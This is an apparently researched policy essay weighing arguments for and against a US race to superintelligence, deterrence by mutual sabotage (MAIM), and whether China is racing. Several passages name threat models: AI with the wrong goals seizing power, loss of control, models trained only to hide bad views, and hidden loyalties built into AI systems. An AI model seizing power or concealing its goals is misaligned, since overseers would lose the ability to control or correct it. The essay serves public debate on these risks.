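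One of his reasons for this forecast is that most work on making language models safe has trained them not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He rejects competition as a reason for a company to keep its plan secret, since a company that lost the race would still want the winner's system to be under control. He also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over, and merely predict that they will prevent it.

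If developers solved the control problem in time, Tegmark's suicide race would become an ordinary arms race again. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* replied that the crux is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks authoritarian rule is much more likely could accept most of what Tegmark says about the technology and still want to race. This reply has less force against Katzke and Futerman's argument, because war and the concentration of power remain dangerous even if control turns out to be easy.

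Tegmark would go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps them accomplish specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Before releasing AGI, a company would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety. He gives the example of jet engines, whose failure rate has to be below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China each to adopt standards out of self-interest, then to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

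This plan is attractive because it needs little trust between the two governments at the start. However, it is hard to separate tools from AGI when one general model can write software, answer medical questions and help design its successor. A government convinced that AGI would decide the next war is also unlikely to hold it back until it is approved, as it would a new drug.

### Power at home

Supporters of a race usually want America to win to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism. Katzke and Futerman share that aim but think winning could defeat it. Whoever controlled a system able to overpower China would have the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. The system might be controlled by one company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and even without one, democracy would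 depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, frames the danger in constitutional terms. James Madison wanted the branches of government to check one another's ambitions so that none could dominate. The paper argues that Congress could not meaningfully oversee an agency that controlled superintelligence, and courts could not enforce their rulings against it. The usual limits on executive power would become "merely advisory". Even if the first people in charge were benevolent, one corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could later turn the country into an autocracy.

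Katzke and Futerman consider building the safeguard into the system itself, so that a superintelligence would put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Somebody would have to choose those principles and find a way to check that the system followed them, and a fast, secret programme leaves little time for that or for public debate. They also suspect that no safeguard could contain so much power. If they are right, the best available outcome of a project meant to save democracy is an enlightened despot.

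In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to keep restraining the government because they have done so for hundreds of years. He calls this a "Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century defender of inherited institutions. The US military could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country, he writes, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. He thinks leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse, because the head of an AI company might be able to use it to overthrow the government, and an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

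But the long record of these institutions depends on soldiers who can refuse orders. The obedient robots he fears in a dictator's hands would obey an American general just as well.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, which stresses the need for speed, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The model is awkward because that chain of command is good at preventing unauthorised use but offers much less protection against the president at the top of it.

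Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined a related choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They argue that if Western developers merged, no rival company would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would also work more closely with the government, and its staff could more easily build a hidden loyalty to a few people into its AI systems. Lawmakers could impose checks, or let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a powerful project could later get such rules reversed, whereas it couldn't simply abolish a competitor with similar technology. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

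They compare one project with several, while Aschenbrenner compares the government with private companies. His point is reasonable if somebody is going to build superintelligence soon anyway. It is weaker against Katzke and Futerman, because they want the United States and China to agree that nobody builds it.

### Doubts about the prize

*Against racing to AGI*, published in July by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), makes a broader case. They say a country is racing when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. Like Katzke and Futerman, they start by granting that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, but unlike that pair, they later question it.

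They list five kinds of catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AGI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- Somebody uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- One AI-driven disruption after another wears society down until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what their owners want.

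Making AGI obedient directly addresses only the first item. The others need laws, agreements between governments and changes in how institutions work, which all take time, and a race leaves less of it. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

Supporters of racing often say that going slower would not help safety much, because researchers need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research consists of finding out when a system is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer can then stop or hold back the system. That is hard for a developer in a race. They add that if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

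The authors then turn to the prize. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine that some generation of AI will let its owner dominate everyone with the previous generation. But progress may be more continuous than that. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, to use the paper's numbers, without being able to dominate one at level 29. Winning would then require a very long lead, and a long lead may be hard to get, for several reasons:

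- Military strength may depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and factories take time to build those even if the designs are brilliant.
- Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, so that catching up is easier than moving ahead. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs.
- State spies can steal model weights. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth can stop the most capable states, the authors put AI companies at two or three.
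- A rival that is falling behind may sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

An intelligence explosion might still give one country a long lead, if its AI systems improved themselves faster than spies or imitators could keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has an advantage only while it controls its systems, and that very fast progress makes control less likely. If they are right, a usable advantage is less likely, but still possible if the leader keeps control.

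Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion so fast that the first project to build AGI would at some point decide what happened next for the world. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. How likely a project is to gain such power depends largely on the speed and scale of the explosion and on how few developers take part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to doubt that a decisive advantage is guaranteed, but they admit that none is conclusive, and no one can quantify how likely such an advantage is.

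### Where the two papers conflict

The two papers agree that the United States should not race, but partly for opposite reasons. Katzke and Futerman argue that the more powerful superintelligence would be, the more dangerous it is to race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that superintelligence could disarm China. If they are right, China would have less reason to bomb data centres, and a system that escaped control would do less damage.

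Doubts that AGI would give a decisive advantage also weaken part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own case. They say that world domination through misuse could happen if AGI gives such an advantage, and that preventive war could happen if states believe it does. Later they discount the expected benefit of winning but not these two risks.

Separating belief from fact removes some of the conflict. Whether China attacks depends on what its leaders believe about superintelligence, while the value of winning depends on what superintelligence can do. If the leaders wrongly believed it was decisive, a race could cause a war over an advantage that didn't exist. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2025 paper, added in 2026 that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

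Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe ways AI could threaten nuclear peace without superintelligence. Autonomous weapons could attack command centres, better intelligence could reveal where submarines and missiles are, and faster military decisions could leave less time to use the hotline. An AI race would speed up all these developments, so their case would hold up better than Katzke and Futerman's if AI stayed well short of superintelligence.

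Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about how much enforcement an agreement would need. Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and they think fear of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond even to small breaches.

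### An advantage short of decisive

Together the papers seem to rule out a race, because racing invites disaster if superintelligence is decisive and isn't worth the risk otherwise. But an advantage could be large without being decisive. AI might give the United States much better cyberweapons and intelligence and a far larger economy, and still leave China able to destroy American cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum exclude this possibility from their definition of a race. They say that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. They add that losing a contest without a finishing line would be less frightening, because the losers could catch up and, at least jointly, resist domination. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they describe as the dominant aim in US politics at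 the time. These distinctions are sensible, but they leave out many people who want to develop AI quickly, including Helberg and Amodei, whose stated hopes fall short of disarming China. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless treat the military superiority that Amodei wants as an example of the decisive advantage.

In this middle case, where nuclear deterrence survives AI, the three dangers shrink by different amounts. China would keep its deterrent and so have less reason for a preventive attack. Loss of control might still be catastrophic, but the argument that the system must be stronger than every army would no longer apply. The danger of concentrated power would shrink only slightly, because taking over one's own government requires far less than disarming China. Aschenbrenner's remark that the US military could already take over the US government supports this.

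The commission asked for AGI, but Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive advantage. With AGI, they say, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by leading its development. Their critique therefore applies fully to the commission's 2024 recommendation only if AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, or if one reads the commission's definition of AGI in its strictest sense.

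### Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence

The other assumption, that governments are well informed, may be the more doubtful one. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. The American government's behaviour has been mixed. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world.

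Katzke and Futerman only briefly address the possibility that China is not racing to build AGI, saying that the United States would then have no reason to race. This doesn't answer Aschenbrenner, who expected China to start racing later. If he is right, the best time for the United States to build a lead is before China starts.

A better answer is that the American project would prompt China to race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the case for such a project works only if the rest of the world doesn't react, and cites the Soviet reaction to the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it may persuade a rival that it has to race too. China would find it hard to miss a merger of the leading American laboratories or a trillion-dollar computer cluster. If it did react late, it would be far behind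 with little time to catch up, and Katzke and Futerman most expect an attack in that situation.

Leaders might also believe in the benefits of winning the race but not in its dangers. They would then race even if the two papers' reasoning is sound, because restraint appeals only to a government that takes war and loss of control as seriously as victory. Rendall and colleagues see signs of this in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but, in their judgement, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

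## Deterrence instead of a dash: mutual assured AI malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treated the danger of a Chinese attack as a reason not to start an American superintelligence project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published three months later in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on the same danger. They argue that if every great power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, none will make one. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

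Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and left a few months later to lead Meta's superintelligence laboratory. All three want the United States to compete hard with China in AI, so their opposition to a Manhattan Project did not come from hostility to the industry. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, named only Schmidt, the best known of the three.

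### The plans they reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors begin by rejecting three strategies that others had proposed. The first is to leave AI companies alone, with no mandatory testing for dangerous abilities and no controls on chip exports. They think this would make it too easy for terrorists to get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second is a voluntary moratorium, starting at once or when a model shows a hazardous ability such as hacking. They doubt that states would observe it, because armed forces want AI that can hack and states could not check whether their rivals had stopped.

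*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the commission's proposed Manhattan Project as its example of a "monopoly" strategy, in which the United States would gather its chips and best researchers at a protected site, build superintelligence there and then dictate terms to everyone else. The paper objects that this plan assumes rivals will accept either lasting inferiority or a catastrophe that engulfs them too, and will do nothing to prevent it. It predicts that China would act well before the project was finished, so a programme meant to make America secure would instead bring on a confrontation.

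Hendrycks said in a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare that nobody could keep an AGI Manhattan Project secret (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, he said, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. Aschenbrenner's plan involves both.

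Hendrycks also thought the plan was out of date. It assumed a large American lead, but by March 2025 he considered the United States and China roughly level except in chips. This separate objection is in slight tension with the main one, because China has less reason to attack in the kind of close race that Katzke and Futerman describe.

### How the threat works

The mechanism begins when a state detects a rival's bid for dominance. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to the AI-assisted research that companies already do. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. That would nominally be 50,000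 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up far less, because experiments need chips and the company would have no more of them than before, but a rival could hardly rely on that bottleneck for protection.

Some dangerous abilities would not count as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a model with expert knowledge of viruses would worry the great powers mainly because terrorists might use it, which gives those powers a reason to cooperate. He expected a very different reaction to AI that could threaten a rival's deterrent by locating its nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

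According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that detects a rival's bid for superintelligence faces danger whether the rival keeps control of it and can use it against everyone else, or loses control and endangers every country. A government in Beijing would therefore want to stop an American project whether or not American researchers had solved the problem of controlling superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises of peaceful use would not help, since Russia, for one, would not believe them, and that even America's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

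This reasoning assumes that the project would succeed in building superintelligence. It might instead produce a very good AI system that falls short of superintelligence, or nothing much. A government that attacked too early would then have risked a war to stop something it could have tolerated.

Next, the state threatens to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the means from mild to severe:

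- espionage, to find out what the project is doing
- covert sabotage, through insiders or hackers
- overt cyberattacks
- physical strikes on data centres
- in dire circumstances, hostilities that go beyond AI

They regard physical strikes as a last resort and probably unnecessary, since cheaper and quieter methods should be enough.

Finally, the threat leads to restraint, because a government that expects to lose its project, however much it has spent, has little reason to begin. Its rivals reason the same way, so nobody makes the bid and nobody has to carry out the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who discuss deterrence as an alternative to racing, point out that in a race each side tries to speed up and slow the other down, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down.

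### Is this already the situation?

The most surprising claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that MAIM is already the default condition between the great powers and needs no treaty to bring it about. The authors' main reason is that AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja list the weaknesses:

- The largest data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of equipment and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground.
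- Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable foreign intelligence service to get in.
- The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

A country could fix some of this, but the work would take years and use money and talent that its competitors were spending on better AI. The other half of the claim is that rivals would have a motive. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

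All this makes a good case that great powers could sabotage each other's AI projects, but a threat deters only a government that knows about it and believes it. Hendrycks and his co-authors have not been consistent on that point. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article from the week the strategy came out, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they "expect it will become the default regime" as nations woke up to the possibility. Two weeks later, Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing where the world "might be at later", and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar yet.

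The later wording seems right, because the vulnerability existed in 2025 without the shared understanding that would turn it into deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which outlines several possible futures for AI governance, similarly says only that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default".

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter raised a related problem, citing the journalist Robert Wright. If superintelligence was only a few years away, a rational adversary should already have been sabotaging American laboratories. The lack of visible sabotage might mean that America's rivals did not share the forecast, or that they expected to steal whatever the Americans built. It might also mean very little, since successful covert sabotage looks like an engineering failure.

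### Measures to keep it stable

If the threat of sabotage arises anyway, governments can still make it less likely to lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them to declare an escalation ladder, a known sequence of responses from mild to severe. A state whose training run was hit by a cyberattack would then recognise the attack as a warning about that run and be less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. A ladder also gives the threatened state options between doing nothing and launching missiles.

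An escalation ladder needs a clear trigger for its first step. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the main red line, and concede that "AGI" is too vacuous to serve as a threshold. That makes it hard to combine deterrence with the commission's loosely defined goal. Recursion is a better threshold, but it is also imprecise. Amodei's account of AI increasingly helping to build its successors suggests a gradual change, and a foreign intelligence agency might struggle to tell whether people at a laboratory still make a few key decisions or none.

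"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes building data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance", the nuclear doctrine of aiming at an enemy's military bases instead of its population. Even a limited attack on a data centre that shares a power supply with a large town would cut off homes and hospitals, and the victim's government would come under pressure to hit back hard. An attack on a remote site with its own power station could stop the project and harm few people.

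The third measure is transparency, because a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to attack out of mistaken fear. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Its history is not very encouraging. President Eisenhower suggested the idea in 1955, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Governments signed a treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War, and the United States left it in 2020.

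For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja mention verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks noted in the interview that Washington had stopped requiring companies to report on their most capable systems, so China might know more about them than the American government did. He suggested that companies at least tell Washington whatever they told the European Union.

Under this plan, a state should avoid making its AI projects too secure. Hendrycks thinks that protecting American companies against a superpower's spies would take many years and drive out much of their workforce, including the many Chinese researchers. Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks that keeping spies out would be destabilizing. Aschenbrenner wanted almost the opposite, a state project secured against Chinese intelligence. The two plans can't be combined, even in part, because every improvement in Aschenbrenner's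 defences weakens the threat MAIM depends on.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make computer systems and workplaces much harder to infiltrate. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states more generally that mutual deterrence requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it.

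### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks said he used the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, and that the two concepts differ in many ways. The table lists the main differences.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the attack | A nuclear attack by the rival | The rival's progress towards AI dominance |
| Target | The rival's country, including its cities | The rival's AI project |
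| Cost of defying the threat | National destruction | The project and the money spent on it |
| What has to be vulnerable | Each side's society | Each side's leading AI projects |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing in particular, since the threatened state acts first |
| Need to know who attacked | Essential | None, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

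The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Under MAD, a state responds to a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker's country, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's unfinished project before suffering any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja say this makes some standard objections irrelevant. For example, nuclear deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish, but a government that fears sabotage has to worry about its project whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

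They compare MAIM with America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The methods are similar, since the attacks on Iran's programme were preventive rather than retaliatory. But Iran is a discouraging example of deterrence. It kept enriching uranium after sabotage had damaged its centrifuges, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. MAD is widely considered a success because neither superpower ever had to carry out its threat, whereas Iran's opponents had to keep attacking because the threat did not persuade its government to stop.

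The size of the penalty explains part of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let p be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds:

(I + (1 − p) × D) / p

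If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 102. If the chance of success is 10%, the gain must exceed 910. Retaliation therefore deters more when it is more severe and when it is more likely.

The same paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint. A state that came second would be too weak to strike back, and if the leader failed to control its AI, the second state would be ruined too. MAIM is meant to provide a different restraint by moving the attack earlier, while the second state can still act.

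But a threat to the project is a weaker deterrent in one respect. It has to be extremely reliable, while a threat to the country can work even when it is fairly unlikely. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, and that the only penalty for trying is the loss of the project. The attempt would still be worthwhile on average unless sabotage worked at least 99 times in 100. This rough calculation leaves out the risk of losing control and the chance that sabotage grows into a wider war, both of which should make a government more careful. It also leaves out the possibility that rivals could sabotage the project repeatedly. Critics have raised this and other doubts, and Hendrycks and Khoja have answered some of them.

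*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that also draws on nuclear strategy but takes the opposite approach to MAIM. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to ordinary deterrence, and it is meant to let rival AI powers coexist with their data centres intact. It would also undercut MAIM, because a state that can credibly punish sabotage has less to fear from a rival's threat of sabotage.

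### The competition that remains

Deterrence covers only the bid for superintelligence. The strategy's two other parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness, deal with terrorists and with ordinary rivalry between states.

Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could help make weapons away from "rogue actors." Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against malicious use. In their Time article, Hendrycks and Schmidt propose treating AI chips more like uranium, keeping close records of where they go and limiting what the best ones may do. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to cooperate on this because neither gains if terrorists acquire a biological weapon.

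Mutual assured AI malfunction gives companies an odd security target, since they should protect their weights well enough to keep out a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence. The target is not absurd, because Chinese intelligence is much more capable than a terrorist group. But a company can't choose who gets the weights after a theft, and a state that stole them could lose them to someone else.

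To keep the United States competitive, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends using AI widely in the armed forces, making chips at home, writing clear laws for AI agents and limiting the political damage from automation. Chips get the most attention because the United States depends on factories in Taiwan. Hendrycks told Frazier that many forecasters saw at least a 20% chance of a Chinese invasion of the island within the decade, which would wipe out America's main advantage. He put China's annual spending on its own semiconductor industry at about $50 billion, roughly the size of the whole CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law of 2022. He complained that much of the American money went to Intel, which in his view did not make serious AI chips.

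The strategy permits a good deal of racing. Hendrycks named robotics, drones and AI chips as fields in which the two countries could keep competing. He assumed AI companies would move as fast as they could, because investors and rivals left them little choice. Companies could keep releasing better models, and armies could keep buying them. Governments would step in only when someone approached a recursion or another threat to the balance of power.

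However, competing in the permitted ways makes a forbidden bid easier to start. A country that wins the chip competition will have the computers needed for a recursion, and better commercial models will do more of the research. Each side could come within a few months of a bid without breaking any rule, and both would then have to watch each other very closely for the last step.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the ban on superintelligence as temporary and conclude with a supervised route to it, in which states proceed slowly and monitor one another. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that states might accept such a project if it was multilateral or came with a clear commitment to share the benefits, but that this would be "much later on". Under this plan, no state could build superintelligence without the others' consent, whereas the commission wanted the United States to get there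 first.

### A forecast or a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* denies, in a list of questions and answers, that it advocates attacks on other countries' AI projects. It says states will be driven to threaten sabotage, and it presents its own proposals as ways to limit the harm. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also describes the core of the paper's argument as a forecast.

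Their other statements go beyond forecasting to recommend policy. The Time article says that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", and calls for stronger cyberattack capabilities and more surveillance of foreign AI programmes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's political arm, was blunter. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, said the strategy was "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action", and urged policymakers to carry it out.

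The denial is fair in the sense that one can advocate a threat without wanting anyone to carry it out, as supporters of nuclear deterrence have done for decades. But a threat deters only if the government making it has the means and seems willing to use them, so the policy would still require the United States to prepare attacks on Chinese data centres and to let China know. Americans would also have to accept that China may do the same to them.

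It is easy to forget that this deterrence is mutual, so a country's own AI projects must also be open to sabotage. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, September 2026) reported that a national security adviser from the Obama years wanted the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development, with strikes on data centres among the options. A government that planned to stop China's project while protecting its own would be using sabotage to pursue the monopoly that Hendrycks et al. reject.

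## Is China racing to build AGI?

On the day the commission published its 2024 report, Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely searched the report's 793 pages and 344 endnotes for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

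Lovely argued that a commission created to study China should have given its evidence that China was racing to build AGI if it wanted Congress to start a race. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. The commission's report described the Communist Party's wish to lead the world in AI and protect the industry from American restrictions, but a government can want both without trying to build AGI.

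### The 2017 plan and the missile gap

Americans who see China as a rival for AGI often cite the AI development plan that its State Council issued in July 2017, with the goal of leading the world by 2030. Lovely read the plan as ordinary industrial policy. Its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. He compared this with a market forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States by the same year. A government that expected AGI to transform the world economy would presumably have aimed higher. The comparison is rough because the trillion yuan covers only the core industry, and the plan has a separate target ten times as large for related industries, though both are sales targets.

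Lovely also found some newer signs of caution. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, had called a July 2024 Communist Party document the clearest indication so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely warned readers not to take such statements at face value, since leaders like to appear cooperative.

The report's technical mistakes made him trust it less. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It also describes generative AI models that "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". These errors suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the draft. But they have little bearing on what China is doing, and the commission does have expertise on China.

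Lovely compared the claim of a Chinese race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. In November 2024, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the country faced a "compute gap", which Lovely saw as an echo of the earlier claim.

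The missile gap is a good example of an alarm that spread without evidence, but it was easier to disprove than a Chinese race to AGI would be, because satellites could photograph missile sites. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but one that trains a shopping assistant looks much like one that trains an AGI.

One reader of Lovely's article, who also doubted that China was racing yet, objected that a 2017 plan was almost useless as a guide to what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024. The reader argued that nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since then, and that any secret Chinese policy of racing was probably recent. Lovely agreed that the plan was not the best evidence, but replied that he had also cited newer material and that the commission's failure to find any evidence of racing was fairly convincing.

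The USCC's public report may leave out some of what the commissioners knew. The commission told Congress that it had received classified briefings that year and that it puts some of what it learns in a classified annex. But none of the briefing topics it listed concerned AI. Kuiken, who proposed the AGI programme, also said he had urged his colleagues not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning, which he would have had little reason to say if the agencies had already given one.

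### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, goes further than Lovely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the idea that the United States and China are racing to dominate the world through AI began as a fiction and "in significant regards" still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage at length. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He accepts that the two countries compete in AI but denies that China is trying to reach AGI first and use it to dominate the world. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States, a point also made in the full title of *China isn’t racing to artificial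 general intelligence*, which he wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke.

*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper he finished with three co-authors in April 2026, describes how technology companies have helped spread the story. One co-author, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, presented much of the material in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Her most telling example is from 2017, when Sam Altman, seeking billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that the company had to keep up with an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. No such project had come to light by 2026.

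Liu shows that companies have cited China to argue for almost any policy they wanted. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including to support looser copyright rules for training data. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell the new president that America "Must Win the AI War", about six weeks before he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

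Companies also disagree about how America should compete with China. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies reach powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, similarly defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction. So some of the officials who talked most about winning a race with China did not think winning meant reaching AGI first.

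However, a company can profit from a true claim, and some of the people making these claims plainly believe them. Rendall and colleagues allow that some may be sincere and others may be exaggerating deliberately. They compare the lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation overstated a foreign threat. The comparison is a reason to check what companies say about China, but it can't establish what China is doing.

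"China" can also mean either the Chinese government or Chinese companies. A speech by the head of a company shows what that company wants, and a good test score shows what its model can do, but neither shows that the government has ordered anyone to build AGI.

### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has described it as DeepSeek's goal since he founded the company in 2023. The heads of Alibaba and Zhipu AI have expressed the same ambition.

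At Alibaba's annual cloud computing conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu called AGI a starting point and set out a roadmap to superintelligence. In that roadmap, AI would learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself. Alibaba had already committed about $53 billion over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, and Wu said it would spend more.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's roadmap to argue that an American moratorium on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. Wu announced the roadmap about a month before the October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The paper misdates the announcement to shortly after the statement, which makes him look undeterred by the warning.

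Alibaba's $53 billion works out at roughly $18 billion a year. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, so Alibaba's yearly figure is less than 3% of theirs. In both countries, much of the money pays for computers that the companies rent out, and Wu was speaking to those customers. His speech is decent evidence of what Alibaba hopes to build, but only weak evidence of a crash programme.

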